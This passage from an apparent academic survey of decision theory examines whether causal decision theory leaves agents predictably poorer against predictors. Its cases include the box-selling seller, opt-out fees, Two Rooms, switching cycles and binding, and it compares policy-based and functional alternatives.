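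The analysis becomes harder if the seller is learning too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a program's estimates may then never settle, because the behavior it is measuring keeps changing. It also discusses a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no general learning rule guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium if each player knows only her own payoffs and what the others have done. The result Arntzenius takes from Skyrms avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players know each other's rules. Some zero-sum games are easier. Bell and colleagues cite a 1951 proof that if two players in such a game each keep choosing the best response to the other's past acts, the frequencies of their acts approach an equilibrium.

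Bell and colleagues suggested that programs might do better by estimating the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that compares whole policies. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold $10 and the other box holds $1. When the predictor is more than 55% accurate, the best policy is to take only the opaque box, and the program does so. It also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

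The program normally ranks policies by their worst case across a set of hypotheses, but that feature isn't needed to explain its success in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn and can calculate what each policy earns. A buyer using the same calculation would decline if the seller foresees her purchase and mix evenly if he foresees only her probabilities, but she would have to know which seller she was facing.

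## Offers made in several steps

A program that learns by trial and error finds out from its losses that buying is a bad idea. A causal decision theorist can foresee the loss and may pay in advance to avoid it. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this foresight to turn an average loss into a certain one. On Sunday, the seller predicts how the buyer will respond to his standard offer on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. He doesn't predict whether she will pay this fee, and she can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

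### Paying to cancel the offer

Suppose the buyer follows Joyce's theory and knows that she will pick a box on Tuesday. On Monday that purchase is not yet one of her options, so she takes into account that the seller has probably foreseen it. She values the purchase at −$0.25, so she pays $0.20 to avoid it, although she would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. If she didn't pay, she would value each box at about $0.69 on Tuesday, even though she would have learned nothing new about the seller.

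Oesterheld and Conitzer want the buyer's loss to be guaranteed because causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate an expected loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers usually require that the bookmaker know no more than the customer. The seller could meet this condition by having somebody else make the prediction and fill the boxes. It would be simpler to sell the buyer a box and then charge her a small fee to return it, but a buyer who foresees that she will pay the fee may not buy the box.

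Causal theorists already accept that an agent's preferences can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor examines her, but she takes both boxes afterwards. Her preference changes because only the earlier commitment could affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer can't explain her change of preference this way. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so she can't affect it on Monday or Tuesday.

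Paying the fee is not itself a mistake, however. If the buyer makes a mistake, it is in what she will do on Tuesday. An evidentialist who knew on Monday that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the fee. The seller would even prefer the buyer to refuse to pay it, since he expects to make 25 cents from her purchase on Tuesday.

Schwarz denies that CDT leads her to pay the 20-cent fee. As before, a torn buyer's purchase is worth $2 − $3r, where r is the probability that the seller predicted the box she ends up buying. If he matches her pick only by luck, she expects a profit on Tuesday, so she doesn't pay the fee. She would pay it only if r were above about 0.73.

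When the seller can predict her pick that well, she has no stable choice on Tuesday. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, and if she is going to decline, she has no reason to pay on Monday. If rationality instead doesn't settle Tuesday's choice, paying makes sense only if she is more than 80% confident that she will buy, since buying loses her 25 cents on average.

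Borchert thinks his case for imprecise credences also applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's offers. If the buyer would decline on Tuesday under the worst-case rule, she has no reason to pay on Monday.

Joyce cannot give a similar answer, because his theory forbids declining on Tuesday. But the opt-out offer is not a problem for a version of CDT that already avoids buying in the standard offer. The main thing the opt-out adds is that the buyer agrees with the seller about the value of her purchase before she makes it, not only after she has paid.

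### A room that guarantees $40

Spencer builds a similar case around the Frustrater, who offers an envelope containing $40 and two boxes that together hold $100. In Two Rooms, which Solomon also calls Two Doors, an agent must enter one of two rooms. Room 1 pays her $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater's offer.

An agent who knows that she follows CDT expects to take a box in Room 2. Suppose the Frustrater always predicts that she will take a particular box, puts the $100 in the other one, and is right about her pick with probability r. When she chooses between the rooms, she values Room 2 at $100 × (1 − r). If r is above 0.65, she therefore prefers the $35 in Room 1, although she could walk into Room 2 and take $40.

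Spencer argues that this violates the Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which some option is known to pay a certain amount to one in which every option pays a fixed smaller amount. She would prefer a room that paid $40 whatever she did to one that paid $35, and adding options to the better room shouldn't make it worse for someone who will choose rationally. The principle doesn't cover people who expect to choose badly, since they may have good reason to avoid temptation. But if CDT is correct, an agent who knows that she follows it doesn't expect to choose badly, so she should prefer Room 2. Spencer concludes that CDT is false. He faults her disposition to take a box in Room 2, not her choice to enter Room 1.

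If the Frustrater can't foresee how she will break the tie, Room 2 is worth $50 to her and she enters it, as the principle requires. If the Frustrater can foresee it, Joyce has to reject the principle, because his theory forbids taking the envelope. Schwarz's view allows a different reply. Someone who thinks that no option in Room 2 is rational can say that the principle doesn't apply, since nobody can enter the room expecting to choose rationally. This reply is consistent, but it implies that adding two boxes to a room with $40 in it can give a perfectly rational agent a reason to stay out.

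Solomon answers that a risk-averse causal theorist may take the envelope, so she expects $40 in Room 2 and enters it. This answer works only if she is sure that she will take the envelope, but at Solomon's equilibrium she is about 85% confident of this. If she acts with probabilities that match her credences, she has about a 13% chance of leaving with nothing. With Solomon's risk function, Room 2 is then worth about $30 to her, so she still enters Room 1.

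### When earlier and later choices conflict

Spencer doesn't think losing money over several choices always shows irrationality. He gives a counterexample adapted from one of Ahmed's cases. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. Before looking inside, she must also bet on whether his prediction was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

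The predictor is right 90% of the time, so she will bet that he was right whichever boxes she has taken. Suppose she starts out thinking his two predictions equally likely. Each cell of the table shows two values for the combination, the first based on her credences before she takes anything and the second on her credences afterwards.

| | Bet that he was right | Bet that he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
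| Take only the opaque box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Take both | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

Before she takes anything, taking both looks $10 better whatever she is going to bet. Afterwards, betting that he was right looks $30 better whatever she took. She therefore loses $15 for certain, although she could have guaranteed herself a gain of $25. The case is structured like a prisoner's dilemma between her earlier and later selves, and Spencer thinks both choices are rational.

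A conflict between two sets of beliefs can't explain the loss in Two Rooms or the loss in the opt-out offer. In Two Rooms, an agent who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box rates every act available in Room 2 at $40 or $50, both before and after entering, and both figures are more than $35. In the opt-out offer, a buyer evenly torn between the boxes rates declining at $0 and each box at about 69 cents on both days, and all of these are better than losing 20 cents.

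Such a conflict is easier to find in Utility Cycle with Switching, a case Gallow uses in *Escaping the Cycle* to test causal theories. An agent takes one of three boxes for free. She may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor has filled the boxes based on which one he expects her to end up with. He is right 80% of the time, and his errors are split evenly between the other two boxes.

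| Predicted final box | A contains | B contains | C contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose she takes A, and let x be her credence that she will keep it. Keeping A is worth 70x − 70 to her, and B is worth 70x. B looks $70 better whatever x is, so she pays $60 for it. The same happens if she starts with B or C. Her final box is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average, although she could have taken that box for free at the start.

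Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help her at the second step, because her decision there is stable. Swapping looks better whether or not she expects to swap, so it is the only ratifiable option. Harper's, Arntzenius's, Joyce's and Schwarz's theories all require it. Gallow points out that his own theory and those of Wedgwood, Barnett, Spencer and Podgorski also require it.

The first step differs because the three boxes are symmetrical, so something has to break the tie. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz accepts that the agent should keep her box if the predictor can't foresee the tie-break, since all three predictions are then equally likely. He later argued that the case leads to a paradox. If her first choice had no rational solution, the predictor couldn't foresee it, so she wouldn't swap, and then her first choice would have a solution. This argument depends on an error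 in Schwarz's payoff table, which lists the contents of A as the payoff for an agent who swaps A for B. With the correct figures and a perfect predictor, being evenly torn between the boxes is worth −$60 to an agent who will swap, and so is each box, which makes being torn stable and removes the paradox.

So an unforeseeable tie-break saves this agent her $60, but it doesn't remove the puzzle. If the predictor correctly predicts her final box with probability s, the next box looks better to her than her own by $150s − $50. This amount is positive whenever he does better than guessing, so there is then some fee she would pay.

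Gallow also gives a version without ties, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks them. If she pays $60, she may take B or go on to choose between A and C. If she doesn't pay, she may take A or go on to choose between B and C. When only two boxes are available, CDT prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Without paying, she would take A, because if she refused it, she would then choose C over B. After paying, she would take B, because if she refused it, she would then choose A over C. She therefore pays $60 to get B instead of A, though she could have refused A and taken B without paying.

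Gallow advises causal theorists to accept these losses. An agent who can't bind her future self is like a series of separate people who can't coordinate. Each may choose rationally, yet together they lose money. He calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. He adds that evidentialists also end up predictably poorer in some sequences of choices.

Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who all care only about the total, and at both steps this agent cares only about her total payoff. But in Spencer's betting case, both selves want the largest total and conflict only because their beliefs differ. Similarly, if the predictor is perfect, an agent who hasn't yet picked a box values taking A and keeping it at $0, and taking A and swapping it at −$60. Once she has taken A, she expects swapping to be $40 better than keeping.

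Schwarz's own explanation is that the setup favors evidentialists. Suppose the predictor foresees that an evidentialist and a causal theorist will both start with A, and that only the causal theorist will swap. The predictor puts nothing in the evidentialist's A. For the causal theorist, he puts a debt of $100 in A and nothing in B. Whatever he predicted about the swap, the next box holds $100 more than the one the agent already has. The second step is therefore a Newcomb problem in which swapping corresponds to taking both boxes.

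This explains why causal theorists of every kind agree to swap, but it doesn't justify the whole sequence. Schwarz concedes that the causal theorist doesn't strictly have worse options at the first step. She could have had the box she ends up with for free, except that she would have swapped that box too. Gallow's reading better explains this part of the loss. The case is still less damaging to CDT than the standard offer, in which the buyer can avoid any loss by declining. Here, every box might contain a debt, and by the time the agent can pay for a swap, she thinks hers probably does.

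### Turning down a free $1,000

Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a case in which the agent's beliefs about the boxes don't change between the two steps. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000. The agent may take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Experimenters scanned her brain five minutes ago to predict which box she would ultimately take, and put the money in the other one. The prediction is right with probability c, which is close to 1. Accepting the $1,000 neither affects which box she will take nor gives her evidence about it.

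Accepting therefore seems obviously right. People who accept win the million as often as people who don't, and they have $1,000 more. But let p be her credence that the million is in A. Her options have these causal expected utilities:

- taking A now: $1,000,000p
- taking B now: $1,000,000(1 − p)
- accepting $1,000 and waiting: $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − c).

Taking one of the boxes now is always worth at least $500,000 to her. If c is 0.99, waiting is worth only $11,000, so she turns down the $1,000. She does so whenever c is above 0.501, because CDT treats a box she takes now as independent of the scan but a box she will take in five minutes as correlated with it.

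Joyce's theory gives the same result. Some box always looks better than waiting, so at equilibrium the agent is certain that she won't wait. Joyce defended refusing to pay for Ahmed's coin on the grounds that the traveler already takes herself to have the even chance she would be paying for. *Frustration and Delay* points out that this defense fails here, because an evenly torn agent can take the $1,000 and still choose between the same two gambles in five minutes.

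Joyce also can't appeal to a conflict between earlier and later selves. If B looks better to her now, it will still look better in five minutes, because accepting the money tells her nothing about the boxes. The argument also doesn't depend on her following CDT at the second step, so she isn't protecting herself from a bad theory. A defender could object that if the million is in B, taking B now is certain to win it, whereas if she waits, she will probably take A. This is true, but people who choose now are just as likely to take the empty box as people who wait.

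Schwarz's version of CDT again does better. If the scan can't predict how a torn agent will break the tie, c is 1/2 for her, waiting is worth $501,000, and she accepts the $1,000. If the scan can predict it, none of her options is stable, since one of the boxes would look better even after she had decided to wait. CDT then requires her neither to accept the money nor to refuse it. She would accept if she ranked unstable states by the payoff she should expect in each, because waiting has the highest expected payoff, by exactly $1,000.

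With the seller's boxes, a buyer can end up refusing a discount, which is equally strange. Suppose the seller offers an evenly torn buyer a lower price if she waits five minutes to choose, and has predicted which box she will buy whether she chooses now or later. Buying now looks worth about 69 cents to her, net of the full $1 price. If he cuts the later price to 10 cents, waiting is worth 0.25 × $3 − $0.10 = $0.65, so on Joyce's theory she pays the full dollar now.

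## Binding oneself before the prediction

In the opt-out case, the buyer could not settle on Monday what she would do on Tuesday. If she could bind herself before the prediction, CDT would recommend it. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes two ways to bind oneself. She might have an extra act that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, or the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Willpower doesn't help someone who follows CDT at every step, because she won't carry out a plan once CDT rejects it. She needs an extra act, such as leaving all her money with a friend until the seller has gone.

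### What binding is worth

Suppose the seller will make his prediction tomorrow and the buyer can bind herself today. Binding herself will influence his prediction, so a causal theorist takes that influence into account. If she binds herself to decline, she gets $0. If she binds herself to toss a coin whose result he can't foresee, she gains at least 50 cents on average. If she doesn't bind herself and picks a box when the offer comes, she loses 25 cents on average. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 25 cents to bind herself to declining, or at least 75 cents to bind herself to the coin.

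The amounts change with the prize and the seller's accuracy. Let x be the prize in dollars and s the probability that he foresees which box she buys. Binding herself to decline saves her the profit he would have made, 1 − (1 − s)x. Binding herself to the coin also earns her at least x/2 − 1 on average, so it is worth at least

(x/2 − 1) + 1 − (1 − s)x = x(s − 1/2).

The coin is worth the prize multiplied by the seller's advantage over guessing. If he is right 55% of the time and the prize is $2.10, the coin is worth 10.5 cents to her, and declining is worth 5.5 cents.

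Only a buyer who would otherwise pick a box has a reason to pay these amounts. An evidentialist without a coin declines anyway, and a ratificationist with a free coin tosses it anyway. The coin's extra value also depends on the seller going through with his offer. If he finds out a customer is certain to toss, he may stay away or, like the sellers who punish randomizing, leave both boxes empty.

The commitment also has to hold when she would like to break it. After the seller has made his prediction, probably that she will decline, she values each box at $1.625, so she would pay her friend almost that much to return her money.

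### Before and after the prediction

The next table gives the causal expected utility of binding herself at two times. The second column is for the case where she expects to end up evenly torn between the boxes, so she thinks each box is full with probability 0.5625.

| | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bind herself to decline | $0 | $0 |
| Bind herself to buy B1 | −$0.25 | $0.69 |
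| Bind herself to toss a coin | At least $0.50 | $0.69 |
| Stay free and pick a box later | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

After the prediction, she still prefers binding herself to decline over staying free, which is why she would pay the opt-out fee. But she now prefers binding herself to buy B1 even more, because CDT treats her choice today as independent of a prediction the seller has already made. So if she has no coin to flip, she binds herself to buy a box. If the seller predicts her final purchase as well as usual, he makes his 25 cents.

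The buyer may not know whether the seller has made his prediction yet. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats Newcomb's problem as a game in which the agent is unsure of the order of moves, and finds that the outcome depends on whether her probability for one order exceeds a threshold. The buyer's choice also depends on a threshold. If m is her credence that the prediction is still to come, binding herself to buy B1 is worth −$0.25m + $0.6875(1 − m), so declining is better only if m is above about 0.73.

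A seller can prevent customers from binding themselves in time by making his predictions before they have heard of him. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born, so she can't influence it by committing herself. Even a buyer who could still influence the prediction has little reason to prepare for an offer she thinks is unlikely. If her chance of meeting such a seller is one in a thousand, binding herself to decline is worth a fortieth of a cent.

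Changing her decision theory has the same limitation. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, CDT requires an agent who can modify herself to stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. People call the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT". As *can you control the past* explains, an agent who has made this change takes one box only if the predictor examined her afterward.

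Some philosophers try to extend the decision back to before the prediction. Neal attributes to Wolfgang Spohn the view that an agent has in effect already decided by then, even if she has never considered the question, because considering it only reveals an opinion she already holds. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. They argue that a rational person's intentions must be coherent over time, and that she should therefore take one box. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion. This seems right for the buyer, who may never have thought about such boxes and may change her mind several times in front of them.

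### Blaming the inability to bind

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that a theory is not at fault for bad results that arise only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and lose nothing.

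Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with more options. Even if she would do well in that problem, this doesn't justify what a theory recommends when she can't bind herself. He objects in the same way to defending CDT by assuming that agents can always randomize. He accepts that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this exception doesn't cover the buyer's loss, since an evidentialist avoids it by declining to buy.

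In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. He also thinks they need to be able to randomize. But even the Binding Principle would not be a defense of CDT in the standard offer, because a buyer who can bind herself only after the prediction binds herself to buying a box and still loses money on average.

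### Following a plan without being bound to it

A buyer who cannot bind herself might still act as though she had. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent who has adopted a good plan carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when considering the later choice on its own. David Gauthier likewise argued that agents facing Newcomb-like problems should evaluate plans rather than separate decisions. So if a resolute buyer decides before the seller makes his prediction that she will decline, she keeps her dollar on Tuesday, even though each box then looks worth $1.625.

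This saves her money without outside help, but she has to have made the plan in time, and she has no obvious reason to act on it. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, argues that allowing for resoluteness brings decision theory's role in assessing whether someone is rational into conflict with its role in guiding what she does. Declining is a success by the standard of her original plan. On Tuesday, though, she wants to know what to do with the boxes in front of her, and having once had a plan doesn't make them any less likely to be full.

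Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, doesn't require any earlier plan. A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem an agent might face. The value of a strategy S is

the sum over all possible worlds w of c(w : S) × u(w),

where c(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and u(w) is the utility she initially gives w. She then does whatever the best strategy specifies for her present problem. Meacham suggests that her initial credences might be those she ought to have before she has any evidence at all. What she has learned still matters, because a strategy can specify different acts for different states of information.

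Meacham concedes that the theory has some strange results. It implies that an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once she is there. The causal version also seems to leave the buyer unprotected if the seller made his prediction before she was born, since her strategy can't influence it.

### Policy-CDT and the peppermint

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar change to CDT, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the policy she would have committed to on Monday if she could have. In the opt-out case, she has four policies: pay the fee, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is always 20 cents better than paying the fee, so she never pays it.

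This removes the guaranteed loss, but she may still lose money on average. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so if she compares the policies on Monday by their causal expected utility, buying one of the boxes looks worth at least 50 cents. She then trades a certain loss of 20 cents for an average loss of 25 cents. She would decline only if she compared the policies as they looked before Sunday.

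Policy-CDT also needs a rule about when the agent would have made her commitment. One suggestion is some time before her first decision in the scenario. Oesterheld and Conitzer test this suggestion with a version of Newcomb's problem that begins on Thursday, when the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. Before Thursday's decision, she would have wanted to commit to taking one box, so under policy-CDT she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan and she would take both boxes, even though the peppermint seems irrelevant to that choice.

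Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what happens if the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the opt-out fee. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs and decision theory. Under ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents because she expects her husband to buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT implies here. If the husband makes his first decision on Tuesday, he has no earlier policy to follow, so he buys a box and his wife still has a reason to pay.

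A buyer who follows policy-CDT still buys a box in the one-step standard offer. She has only one decision to make, so her policies are just her three acts, and the seller made his prediction yesterday.

A defender could answer the peppermint objection by counting only plans that the agent has adopted, as McClennen does. Someone who ate a peppermint on Thursday without knowing about the boxes adopted no plan for them, so the peppermint makes no difference. But then a buyer whom the seller surprises has no plan to protect her either.

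Alternatively, the buyer could always evaluate her policies from the same early point, as in cohesive decision theory. The peppermint then makes no difference, and she refuses the one-step offer if the seller made the prediction after that point. But for the same reason she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal theorists want to avoid. S. A. Barnett accepts this result in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, which discusses AI systems whose code others might read and exploit. Barnett thinks CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem and develops a causal theory of policies to correct it.

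The couple's problem is harder to solve. Meacham mentions a version of his theory that chooses one strategy for all possible agents together, which would let the husband and wife coordinate. That version requires initial credences that aren't specific to either of them. A causal theorist could answer more simply that the wife isn't responsible for her husband's choice and does the best she can given what he will do. The theorist could say the same of the buyer on Monday, but then policy-CDT would lose much of its appeal.

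Comparing whole plans can also cost an agent money. Schwarz, in *A plan you shouldn't follow*, describes a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, of which the agent may open one. A psychologist has put $10 in the box she thinks the agent would open there and nothing in the other. If the agent thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box, planning to go right and open a particular box is worth $5, so the best plan is to go left. But if the psychologist is reliable, an agent who goes right and then picks a box will probably get $10. Comparing plans would show her this only if she again evaluated them from a time before the prediction.

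### Good dispositions and rational acts

Functional decision theorists treat an agent's wish to bind herself as evidence against her theory. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Commitments take foresight and can be expensive, so a theory that doesn't need them is better. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT fails this test before the seller predicts, because it then values a policy of following CDT at −$0.25 and a policy of declining at $0.

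One of their examples is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver detects lies 99% of the time. Once she is safe, paying gains her nothing, so she won't pay if she follows CDT or EDT. If she foresees this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her behind. A functional decision theorist pays and gets the ride.

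An evidentialist can therefore need to bind herself too. She also needs to in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where CDT and EDT each recommend taking both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates the average winnings when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Followers of either theory get $11,000, but they would get $990,010 if they had bound themselves to take only the second box whenever it was full. An agent who wants to act as she would have bound herself to act has to choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and also disregard what she has observed. The buyer needs only the first change, because her boxes are closed.

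Critics object that CDT and EDT recommend later choices that conflict with earlier plans. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows that, on the assumptions behind this objection, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. Such conflicts are therefore weaker evidence against CDT in particular, although a defender of functional decision theory could reject one of the postulates.

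Causal theorists usually reply that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it produces are irrational. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, Simon Burgess and Joyce both accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself to something it would later be rational to avoid. Schwarz adds that someone who has bound herself to take one box doesn't later decide to take it, because she has turned her future self into something like an automaton. The success of her earlier commitment therefore doesn't show that taking one box would be a rational decision.

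He also doubts that a one-boxing disposition pays in general. In his example Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but agents with a one-boxing disposition get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. An agent who doesn't know which problem is more likely can't tell which disposition will make her richer.

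The buyer could also meet a benefactor who gives a dollar to anyone he predicts would buy from the seller. Binding herself to decline would cost her money on average if she were more than a quarter as likely to meet the benefactor as the seller. But she has more reason to prepare for the seller, because he profits from his offer while the benefactor loses money. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues similarly about Newcomb's problem that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare.

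In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about instead of how they decide. Someone too proud to give in to blackmail can refuse to pay while following CDT. A buyer who disliked buying from predictors enough would decline without any commitment. Her dislike would have to be worth at least $1.625, which is what she would expect to gain from buying a box once she had decided to decline. If it were worth only $1, her credences would reach equilibrium at 1/3 for each of the three acts, and the seller would still profit from her if he foresaw which box she would buy.

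The distinction between good dispositions and rational acts works better for Newcomb's problem than for the standard offer. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box makes people rich because the predictor responds to it, and the act of leaving the $1,000 behind adds nothing to their winnings. In the standard offer, the seller gives the buyer nothing for being disposed to decline. She gets $0 from declining whatever he predicted, so the disposition saves her money only by making her decline.
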